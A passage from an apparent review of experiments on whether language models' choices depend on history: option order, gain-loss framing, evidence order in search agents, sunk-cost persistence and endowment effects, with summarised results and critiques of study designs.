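Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed the odds between them. On a similar index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. But both indices partly measure decisiveness. A unit of utility moved Gemma 4's logits almost 40 times as far as Llama's, so a small inconsistency in value lowers Gemma's score far more.

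Rewording also mattered. When Buchanan and Foster replaced full sentences with a compact list of the same numbers, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost indifference to risk, while Gemma 4's stayed near 0.0045. So an estimate of a model's risk attitude from a single wording could be quite stable or almost meaningless, depending on the model.

Asking for reasoning increased the position effect in all four models tested, in contrast to the results of Li and colleagues. Dividing the position effect by the weight a model puts on returns converts it to percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as roughly 4.5 extra points when the model answered immediately and 14 when it explained its reasoning first. In Qwen 3 8B, reasoning also switched the effect to favouring the second option. One likely reason for the contrast with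 Li and colleagues is that reasoning about an exam question can lead to the correct answer wherever it is listed, but there is no correct attitude to risk. The four models were also small, with eight or nine billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

### What averaging over orders can hide

The usual remedy is to present both orders equally often and average the choices. This stops position from favouring either option overall, but a model that always picks the first option will then choose X half the time, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns against reading that 50% as indifference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its choices gave no usable estimate of what it would pay for anything.

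*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues instead that many models pick "A" in both orders to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. The paper's evidence is that averaging over orders makes the choices fit a utility function much better. Buchanan and Foster's results partly support this, since position decided the choice most often when the options were similar in value. But a model would give the same answers if it had a real preference that was weaker than its position bias. Slightly improving one option could distinguish the two cases. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option in both orders, while a model with a strong position bias would often still pick whichever option came first.

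Even averaging exact probabilities across both orders loses information. Suppose X is worth one unit more than Y, and being listed first adds three units to an option. The model chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, but the model would choose X 73% of the time if position had no effect. *DIAL* (2026), a method for language models that act as judges, estimates the order effect separately for this reason. It shows that averaged probabilities generally don't match any single set of scores for the options.

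The position effect can make a matched-state test miss a real effect of history. Suppose that after a different history the same model values Y one unit above X. It now chooses X 45% of the time on average, so the two histories seem to differ by 10 points. Without the position effect, the difference would be 46 points. An experimenter who can read the probabilities should apply Buchanan and Foster's correction to the log-odds after each history before comparing them.

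### Gains, losses and named experiments

A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. In the best-known example, people choose between a certain option and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people. The certain option is described either as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. People tend to take the certain option under the first wording and gamble under the second.

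Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested four such scenarios in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, writing each in both wordings and randomising the position of the options. All six models answered without extended reasoning. They chose the safe option 27 to 79 points less often under loss wording. The gap was smallest in Gemini 2.5 Flash and largest in Llama 4 Maverick.

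The models could also read a few cards with more detail before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The smaller gaps don't necessarily mean those models became less sensitive to wording. Most cards gave reasons to choose the safe option, which the models already chose almost every time under gain wording. The cards could therefore narrow the gap by increasing safe choices under loss wording, even if the wording had the same influence as before.

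*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared conversational models with reasoning models. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary of its results for 20 models, only the conversational ones were sensitive to the frame. These models also chose differently when a gamble appeared as a list of past payoffs, such as 15 of $100 and 5 of $0, instead of stated odds, such as a 75% chance of $100. The model never played the gamble, so this difference only resembles history dependence. A list of 20 results can also be weaker evidence than a stated probability. With the uniform prior used for the slot machines, 15 wins in 20 imply a 73% chance of winning next time.

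Reasoning does not always remove framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a medical treatment, an investment or another serious decision. They presented the same odds in two ways, as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out long reasoning, did so in 21.6%. Only 0.63% of cases flipped directly between "yes" and "no". Most of the other changes were from "uncertain" to "no", or from "yes" to "uncertain", when the wording mentioned failure. Recommendations differed more between wordings than between repeated answers to the same prompt. In a smaller follow-up test, restating the odds in a standard form cut the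 rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%.

A model might also show a framing effect because it recognises the experiment, as gpt-oss-120B may have done in the conformity test. To check this, Bose again compared prompts that named the experiment with prompts that did not, and tried each with both textbook content and invented content of the same structure. For framing, the textbook version is the disease outbreak, and the invented one involves fictional logistics failures. Bose also varied whether the prompt gave the model a personality. The framing effect is

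P(certain option | gain wording) − P(certain option | loss wording)

and the human benchmark is about 0.50. For gpt-oss-120B with no assigned personality, the results were:

| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook content | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented content | 0.019 | 0.787 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, which could have hidden a weak framing effect. This is less likely given another condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was sceptical and independent-minded. The model then chose the certain option only around 50% of the time, leaving room for a framing effect in either direction. The effect was still only 0.037 with textbook content, and with invented content it was −0.144, the reverse of the human pattern. When the prompt also named the experiment, the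 sceptical personality reversed the effect for both kinds of content, to −0.319 and −0.456.

The effect was larger with invented content than with textbook content, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were simply repeating the famous result. The model may instead have learned a general pattern for how framing experiments turn out. Bose has proposed, but not yet run, a test that gives the task the wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task. The framing study covers only one model and one scenario of each kind. Its near-zero results do not hold for language models in general, because Chandramouli and Gernand found large gaps in their six models.

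### When the order of evidence changes what an agent looks for

In the studies so far, the model sees all the options before it answers, whereas a search agent sees a few results and then decides what to look at next. Xiao and Yu studied this using worlds with invented names and events, so a model can't answer from memory. Each world has 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words, and a program records which answer each document supports. The agent has one tool that searches by keyword and returns up to three titles with short snippets, and another that opens a document in full.

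In one world, the agent was asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents supported the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two supported Maren Morrow. Xiao and Yu swapped whether a Morrow document or an Ashdown document appeared at the top of the first page of results. The agent had three tool calls, including searches. In a control, Xiao and Yu supplied all five relevant documents in full and varied which came first.

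The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the misleading document came first. The last two columns cover only the runs with that order.

| Model | Effect when searching | Effect with all evidence supplied | Opened a document supporting the right answer | Still gave the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 96% | 4% |
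| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 95% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 29% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 97% | 69% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 91% | 66% |

Xiao and Yu also tested Claude Fable 5 and estimated an effect of 9.6 points, but so many of its responses were empty that the true figure could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points. The other nine effects are clear. GLM-5's effect may be small partly because it declined to choose either name in 89% of its searches. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

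Order can matter more when an agent searches for evidence than when it is given all of it, because order affects which evidence the agent collects. Suppose a search returns two documents, one of them misleading. The agent always opens the first result, stops there half the time, and otherwise opens both and answers correctly. It will be wrong half the time when the misleading document comes first and never when it comes second. If the experimenter gave it both documents, it would answer correctly in either order.

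Claude Opus 5 came closest to this pattern. It opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened such a document and still usually chose the misleading answer, so failing to open one can't be the main reason for their errors. The agents chose which documents to open, so these comparisons don't prove that opening a supporting document caused the better answers.

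The control also gave the models better evidence. An agent that searches once and opens one document for each name has used all three of its calls and seen one document on each side. In the control, which supplies every document, it sees three on one side and two on the other. Xiao and Yu caution that the conditions differ in the available evidence as well as in the need to search, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of searching alone.

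In another of their experiments, early information clearly changed what agents looked for. The user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna then put the suggested name in 79% of its search queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. It found opposing evidence 55.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Telling Luna to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis raised its accuracy by 30 points. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 open more opposing evidence but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points.

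During a search, the order or wording of options can change the agent's actual history, leaving it with different evidence and perhaps fewer tool calls. An experimenter would have to equalise the evidence and the remaining tool calls before testing whether the route itself matters to the agent.

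## Do language models persist because of what has already been spent?

The company with the unfinished project would show a sunk-cost effect, also called escalation of commitment, if it finished the project at a loss because it had already spent $10 million. Researchers have looked for this effect by describing a failing project in a prompt, giving an agent the record of a failed search, and letting a model build up progress in a game. Models showed little or no effect in most of the written scenarios, but they often persisted too long in the other two settings.

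### Failing projects described in a prompt

Bose compared prompts about a failing project with and without a sentence about earlier investment. In people, such a sentence raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, Bose found no difference in nine of twelve conditions, and differences of one, two and three responses out of 160 in the other three. Naming the experiment in the prompt had produced large conformity and framing effects in the same model, but it made no difference here. The model therefore doesn't reproduce every textbook result that a prompt mentions.

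Bose told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. This prevents the model from treating past spending as evidence of quality, but it also makes one option clearly better, so a weak preference for finishing might not change any choices. Bose suggests that the human effect may depend on pride, loss aversion and anticipated regret, which may have no counterpart in a text task, but adds that a behavioural experiment can't establish this. Bose tested one model on one familiar and one invented scenario, and notes that an earlier study by Pagliaro also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

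Jev never chose to invest either, although earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing. Imperatrice and colleagues used Arkes and Blumer's original scenario and an edited version. The rise was larger in the edited version, so it didn't depend on the exact original wording. In the original scenario with "No" listed first, earlier spending multiplied the odds of investing by about 7.6. The same multiplier would raise a 50% chance of investing to 88%, but the measured probabilities were very low, and the effect near 50% could be much smaller.

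Some newer models have leaned in the opposite direction. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on five escalation scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Each scenario has two versions with the same decision-relevant facts, but only one includes the manipulation that leads people to escalate. On average, all seven models moved away from the human pattern, although five scenarios were too few to show that the reversal is reliable.

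Kraishan also varied how long the models could reason and found no reliable reduction in bias across the six biases studied. The test was limited, however, because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens per answer whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models with the same collection of scenarios. They report one average for sunk costs, anchoring and two other judgement biases, so their results don't show how the models responded to sunk costs alone.

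### Responsibility for a bad investment

In a 1976 experiment, the organisational researcher Barry Staw had people invest a company's money, showed them the results, and had them invest again. They were most likely to put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted this experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini in four studies, with 6,500 trials in total.

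In the first study, one of two divisions had already received $10 million, and the model divided another $20 million between them. In some trials the model had made the first investment, and in others a predecessor had. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Model's own choice | Predecessor's choice |
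|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave about $530,000 less to a division it had chosen itself than to one its predecessor had chosen. Staw found the reverse in people. The results affected the model's decisions much more than who had chosen the division did. Because results are evidence about a division's future earnings, an agent that ignores sunk costs should respond to them too.

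The comparison between the model and its predecessor has some weaknesses. When the model was responsible for the first investment, the researchers added to the prompt that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. This gave the model a forward-looking reason to be careful with a failing division. The model also chose its own first division, while the researchers picked the predecessor's at random, so the two groups may have faced different second decisions. Every trial included an earlier investment of $10 million, so the study measures the effect of responsibility but not of spending.

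In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When the division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to put more money into it, the model did not support this in any of 500 trials.

### Groups and characters with a stake in the outcome

The other two studies by Barkett and colleagues produced much more persistence. In one, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a bad investment. When one agent decided and the other only advised, 46.2% of the 249 discussions ended in escalation. When the two were peers and decided jointly, 99.2% of the 251 discussions ended in escalation.

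The gap suggests that group structure matters, but it doesn't show that past spending does. Every discussion followed a failed investment, so there are no peers without a failed investment to compare against. Two agents who have to agree might settle on one division and then reinforce each other's arguments, whatever the company had spent.

The paper's reported figures are also inconsistent. It lists the share of money that went to the consumer division as 0.462 for the groups with a leader and 0.992 for the peers, the same figures as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 0.73 over all the discussions, but the paper gives an overall share of 0.487. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so it is hard to know how the agents divided the money.

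In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was now declining, and a rival division was gaining ground. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

Barkett and colleagues attribute this to the character's identification with the division, but the prompt also gave the character a financial interest in it. The character, an executive, held stock options that depended on the declining division and faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible job loss. Suppose $1 million would earn the company $0.8 million in the declining division and $1.2 million in the other. An executive who cared only about the company would fund the other division. But if the options paid 10% of the declining division's earnings and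 nothing from the other division's, the executive would gain $80,000 only by investing in the declining one. A selfish executive who had joined the company that morning with the same options would make the same choice.

The study had no control group, so Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, which an executive with these incentives shouldn't necessarily choose. The prompt also presented the character as a leader confronting sunk costs, so the model may have recognised what the researchers were testing. The researchers could have separated these explanations by moving the options to the other division while keeping the executive's history, or by keeping the options and removing the history.

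### Agents that continue a failed search

Xiao and Yu's sunk-cost experiment measures past effort in search steps rather than money. One question is which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer goes through a delegation to the event. The delegation's leader, Dagny Hollman, was the curator and later founded Cobalt Laboratories. A false trail goes from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which has no connection to the answer.

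The agent starts with ten recorded steps, either along the false trail or through unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu count a switch in strategy if at least one of the agent's searches returns mostly documents from the productive route.

With the unrelated record, every model except Qwen3-Next switched in every world. The table's second column shows how much less often each model switched after the dead-end record. The third shows how much more often it switched when the prompt credited the same dead-end work to another assistant, so an agent loyal to its own work would have a positive figure. The last two columns come from the version in which the agents did the early searching themselves.

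| Model | Drop in switching after a dead end (points) | Extra switching when the work was someone else's (points) | Reached an unrigged search | Switched, among runs that reached one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | −8.0 | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | −3.0 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
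| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | −1.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 2.0 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not run | 1.0 | 49.5% | 80.6% |

The dead-end record clearly reduced switching in eight of the nine models that received it. Fable 5 is missing because its safety filters reject fabricated tool histories. Apart from Qwen3-Next, the effects are modest, and even Opus 5 left the false trail in 85% of worlds. But they show that recent, capable agents can be slower to change direction after unsuccessful work, and that the length of the record isn't the reason.

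The agents could behave this way without valuing their past effort. The record contains no statement that the false trail goes nowhere, so an agent may keep following the trail because it still expects it to work. The amount of past work had no consistent effect. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps, and the other models changed little or not at all as the record grew from two steps to ten. Two documents with promising names could mislead an agent, but an agent that valued past effort would have little reason to persist after only two free search steps.

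The prompt may also have encouraged persistence. After the record of earlier searches, the user asked the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off". An agent that took this literally would continue along the false trail because the user had asked it to. The measure of switching also counts an agent as failing to switch if it stops searching and answers immediately, but answering immediately looks more like overconfidence than commitment to a line of investigation.

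Crediting the work to someone else made no detectable difference for any model. For eight of the ten, Xiao and Yu ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction. For Qwen3-Next, the estimated rate of switching was lower after another assistant's work than after its own. These results count against the idea that agents persist to defend their own decisions.

But it doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* cites studies suggesting that people may also persist because of what others have invested. An agent that disliked waste in general would treat both records alike. The ownership test also used a short written summary of the earlier steps, not the full record of tool calls that reduced switching in the main test. Ownership could still matter when the agent sees the full record.

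When the agents did the searching themselves, most of those that reached an unrigged search still changed direction. Opus 5 gives the clearest result, because it reached one in almost every run and then switched 85% of the time. That is close to its rate with the supplied record, which suggests that a fabricated history can be a reasonable substitute for a real one, at least for this model. But the agents' own searches used up part of their 12 calls, and the supplied records didn't. This version also had no neutral condition, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would have switched without the dead end.

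### Filling a fishing net

In the third kind of experiment, past effort produces something useful. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models play a game that Holton and colleagues designed to study why people stick with goals for too long. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each turn offers a different amount of each animal, and the player takes one of the offers. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, but taking a different one empties it first. Each full net earns a point. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so it can be worth abandoning a partly filled net.

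Suppose a net holds 30 animals and already contains 20 crabs, and each turn offers 2 crabs or 5 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, the player should continue with crabs, because filling the net would take five more turns, while starting again with octopuses would take six. If the net contained only 14 crabs, filling it with crabs would take eight more turns, so the player should switch.

The crabs in the net are therefore part of the present state, like the company's bank balance. They bring the player closer to the next point, so a player who ignores the past should still take them into account. Staying is a mistake only when switching would be better even after allowing for the lost crabs.

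Molinaro and colleagues measure this mistake with an indifference point. A tree-search program looks ahead through possible future turns and calculates how much better or worse it would be to abandon the current net than to stay with it. The indifference point is the value of this difference at which the player is equally likely to stay or leave. It is zero for an optimal player, positive for one who stays too long, and negative for one who leaves too early. Each model played 40 games.

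| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not reported | Not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animal in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments to imitate people, gave up too early.

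We can't tell from a positive indifference point why a player stays. In the unfinished project, the experimenter compares an agent's cutoff after spending with its cutoff after no spending, but in the fishing game, the experimenter compares a single cutoff with the best possible play. A player could stay too long because it gives weight to past effort, or because it plans badly, expects the crab offers to recover, or tends to repeat its last action.

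Some models show signs of general weakness. Qwen3 32B had almost the same indifference point as Gemini 2.5 Pro but filled five fewer nets, and it more often picked the wrong animal when it did switch. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that Qwen's resemblance to people came from playing poorly overall. They also warn that Gemini may have been trained on the original human data, which are public.

In the paper's main game, players choose one of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe. They can change potion without losing any ingredients or progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, even though only 7% of its attempts succeeded. Its refusal to change animals therefore more likely reflects a tendency to repeat itself than a reluctance to waste a half-full net. The same argument doesn't work for GPT-5, which repeated its choice just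 as often but succeeded 87% of the time, so it was collecting easy successes.

A matched-state version of the fishing game could test directly for a sunk-cost effect. One player would collect 14 crabs in two turns and another in seven, and both would then face the same offers with the same number of turns left. If the players care only about filling nets, they should make the same choice, even if they plan badly, as long as they make the same mistakes. The experimenter would also need to make clear that past offers give no further information about future ones. A difference could still come from habit, because the longer history contains more repetitions of the same choice.

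### Why the experiments disagree

The designs differ in how much the model has to work out. Bose's prompts state which option is better. A search agent has to discover that its current line of search won't succeed, and a model playing the fishing game has to judge what will happen many turns later. In the search and fishing settings, a model can therefore persist because it misjudges the future, even if it places no value on past effort.

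Agents also persist in experiments that don't vary their past spending. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that query a source that keeps failing. Agents that knew they had eight actions typically gave up and answered on the eighth. Those allowed sixteen waited until the sixteenth, making about twice as many calls without any gain in success. Both groups had made the same effort by the eighth action, so the second group continued because it had budget left.

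Underestimating the remaining cost can have a similar effect. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents more often underestimate than overestimate how much more of their budget a task will need. If the company in the earlier example thought that finishing would cost $3 million instead of $5 million, it would expect a profit of $1 million and continue. On its own, this error would affect the decision equally with or without earlier spending. It would produce an apparent sunk-cost effect only if earlier spending lowered the estimate, for example by making the project seem nearly finished.

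Other agents explore too little, so they look attached to whatever they did first. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that the model had settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of them. In 13, it repeated invalid actions despite clear feedback that they didn't work. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners 50 times and often committed to the worse one within a few rounds.

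Continuing with an attempt that eventually fails may also have been reasonable at the time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes randomly assigning different reasoning budgets to the same model, to measure how much its chance of success improves with extra reasoning. Without that measurement, an observer can't tell whether a long failed attempt was a mistake or a sensible risk.

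These explanations fit the failed searches and the fishing game at least as well as a preference for honouring past effort does. Xiao and Yu's experiment could separate them if both conditions stated that the committee trail was a dead end and the delegation trail was productive, and neither asked the agent to continue from the same place. If agents then switched equally often after both records, beliefs or instructions probably caused the original effect. If they still switched at different rates, the main candidates would be repetition and a preference for finishing the work.

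Jev's result is harder to explain by poor exploration or planning, since the model makes a single choice and has nothing to search for. The earlier investment may have changed its estimate of the project's return, or it may have learned from human writing that people who have invested tend to invest again. It may also prefer to continue projects that have already received investment. Stating the expected return in both versions would test whether a changed estimate explains the effect.

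## Do ownership and reference points change what language models value?

In the sunk-cost experiments, past spending might have given an agent a reason to continue. The past can also set an agent's reference point, the level against which it counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. If a company's shares now trade at $350, an investor who paid $300 for one may see a gain, while an investor who paid $400 may see a loss.

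Two patterns in human choices involve reference points. The endowment effect is the gap between the lowest price people would accept to give up an item and the highest price they would pay to get it. Loss aversion is a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### How a reference point can change a choice

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, measures each outcome x from a reference point. A common version of its value function is

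v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

λ is the extra weight on losses. If α is below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before. The best-known human estimates are α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, which make a $100 gain worth 57.5 and a $100 loss worth −129.5. Setting α to 1 isolates the effect of λ. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 is then worth ½ × 6 − ½ × λ × 5, so a person accepts it if λ is below 1.2.

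Now suppose two investors each own one share priced at $350. They can sell now or wait a day, when the price will be $300 or $400 with equal probability and they will have to sell. With the human estimates, their options have these values:

| Purchase price | Sell now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 31.3 | 28.8 | Sell |
| $400 | −70.4 | −64.7 | Wait |

The investor who paid $300 takes the certain gain, and the one who paid $400 gambles on breaking even. Economists call this the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. The difference in this example comes from α, and if α were 1, both investors would be indifferent. Loss aversion doesn't cause it, because λ multiplies both values in the second row equally.

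### Why ownership alone doesn't show history dependence

A mug's seller and buyer differ in what they currently own. Current holdings are part of the state, like the company's bank balance in the sunk-cost example, so an agent with a state-based preference could still dislike giving up what it has. Loss aversion can also be state-based. An agent that measures gains and losses from its current wealth may refuse the same coin toss regardless of how it got its money.

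A matched-state test would vary only the purchase price or past wealth. In the share example, both investors would need the same amount of cash now, even though one paid $100 more for the share. They would also need to be told the same odds, because a share that has fallen from $400 may seem likely to keep falling. Finally, they would need the same number of rounds left and no tax on gains, since with a tax, how much each investor keeps would depend on the purchase price.

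### Models that would sell for less than they would pay

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, had models price small items such as mugs, notebooks and umbrellas. In one prompt, the model had just received the item and had to give the minimum price it would accept. In the other, it did not own the item and had to give the maximum it would pay. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its minimum selling price averaged $5.17 and its maximum buying price averaged $7.89, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The researchers found the same reversal in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B.

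The selling prices might have reflected an assumption that a seller wants to get rid of the item. To check, Tak and colleagues tried two more selling prompts with Qwen3-4B. In one, the seller had bought the item and wanted to get rid of it, and the model's price was $3.84. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, and the price was $4.13. The model's selling price was much lower than its buying price even when the buyer had proposed the sale.

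These two prompts also come close to comparing histories, because the model owns the same item after either buying it or receiving it as a gift. But only the first prompt describes the owner as wanting to get rid of the item, which is a good reason to accept less. The 29-cent difference therefore doesn't show that the model's valuation depends on how it got the item.

Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a price they consider fair instead of bargaining for themselves. A model that favored the other party would ask for little when selling and offer a lot when buying, which fits the reversed gap. They did not test this explanation directly. The prices were also hypothetical, so the model lost nothing by favoring the other party.

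### How much weight do models give to losses?

Tak and colleagues also offered models coin tosses with gains and losses of $5 to $14. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before choosing, their estimated λ was about 1, meaning they weighted gains and losses roughly equally.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) compared models' choices with how they said outcomes would feel. Nine models chose between a sure amount and a gamble, with outcomes from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the human benchmarks of about 2. Most models usually chose the option with the higher expected value, but they preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal.

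By contrast, when each prompt asked for a rating of feelings about a single outcome, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway to the bottom. People who did the same task rated gains and losses about equally.

When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. Including a model's own earlier ratings in the prompt had a weaker effect in the same direction. A model could therefore rate the same £5 gain differently depending on what it had rated before, but this may only reflect how it used the scale. The ratings also didn't reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did, so they are poor evidence of what the models act on.

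Marks and Vollberg found the stronger ratings for gains in a base model too, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that later training is not the only source of the pattern.

### Does being behind make models take risks?

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Payne tested whether models take more risks when a story describes losses. Each story offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options had the same expected value. In the loss versions, the points were losses that the choice could prevent. Five models answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often they chose the certain option.

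| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts less caution in every loss version, but caution clearly fell in only three of the six stories. In the career story, all five models became more cautious.

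The current state can explain the largest effect without a reference point from the past. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied, and in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The score is part of the state, and a coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble when far behind. GPT-4o gave this reason for choosing the riskiest play.

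Payne argues that models learn these attitudes to risk from language. As evidence, he gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in mathematical symbols, and both said they were indifferent every time. But o3's published reasoning treats value as a linear function of the points gained, which makes three options with the same expected value equally good. If the symbolic prompt supplied that assumption, as the reasoning suggests, the result shows that the models could do the calculation, but not what they would prefer without a story.

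### Do trading agents look back at the purchase price?

Researchers have tested for the disposition effect in single questions and in simulated markets. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a question in which the model owns two assets, one that has recently risen in price and one that has fallen, and must say which it would rather sell. The researchers also swap the two assets to control for any preference for a particular one. But a model might still sell whichever has risen because it expects the price to fall back.

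In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let language-model agents trade with each other for 20 periods. Each started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and each share paid an average dividend of 0.7. With a guaranteed buyout at the end, a share was always worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14 units. Across markets using 14 models, Ouyang and Sui found a strong disposition effect.

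An agent that ignores its purchase price could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it knows a share is worth 14 and buys one for 12. It should sell if the price rises to 16 and hold if the price drops to 10. It would then appear to sell winners and keep losers, although it is only comparing the current price with the share's value.

Ouyang and Sui also had the agents forecast prices and adjusted for those expectations. The agents still sold more when the price was above their own average purchase price. They tended to expect recent price movements to continue, which should have encouraged them to keep shares that had risen. Expectations are therefore a less likely explanation for the selling, although the forecasts reached only ten periods ahead and may not capture everything an agent believed.

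However, the agents' wealth was not equal. They all started with the same cash and shares, but their later holdings and purchase prices depended on their own trades. An agent that bought at a low price may also have had more cash, or a different strategy, than one that bought at a high price. This is the same selection problem as with the economist in the coffee queue. Comparing agents in the same period would equalise the market price and the time left, but not their holdings. A stronger test would put two copies of an agent in the same situation, with the same cash, and change only the recorded purchase price.

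Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, came closer to this design. They asked models single questions about situations with the same current and purchase prices but a different past high or low. They report that some models sold more readily at a gain than at a loss, and that the models' willingness to take risks varied with the purchase price and with past highs and lows. A preference that depended only on current holdings and prospects would not change with a past high.

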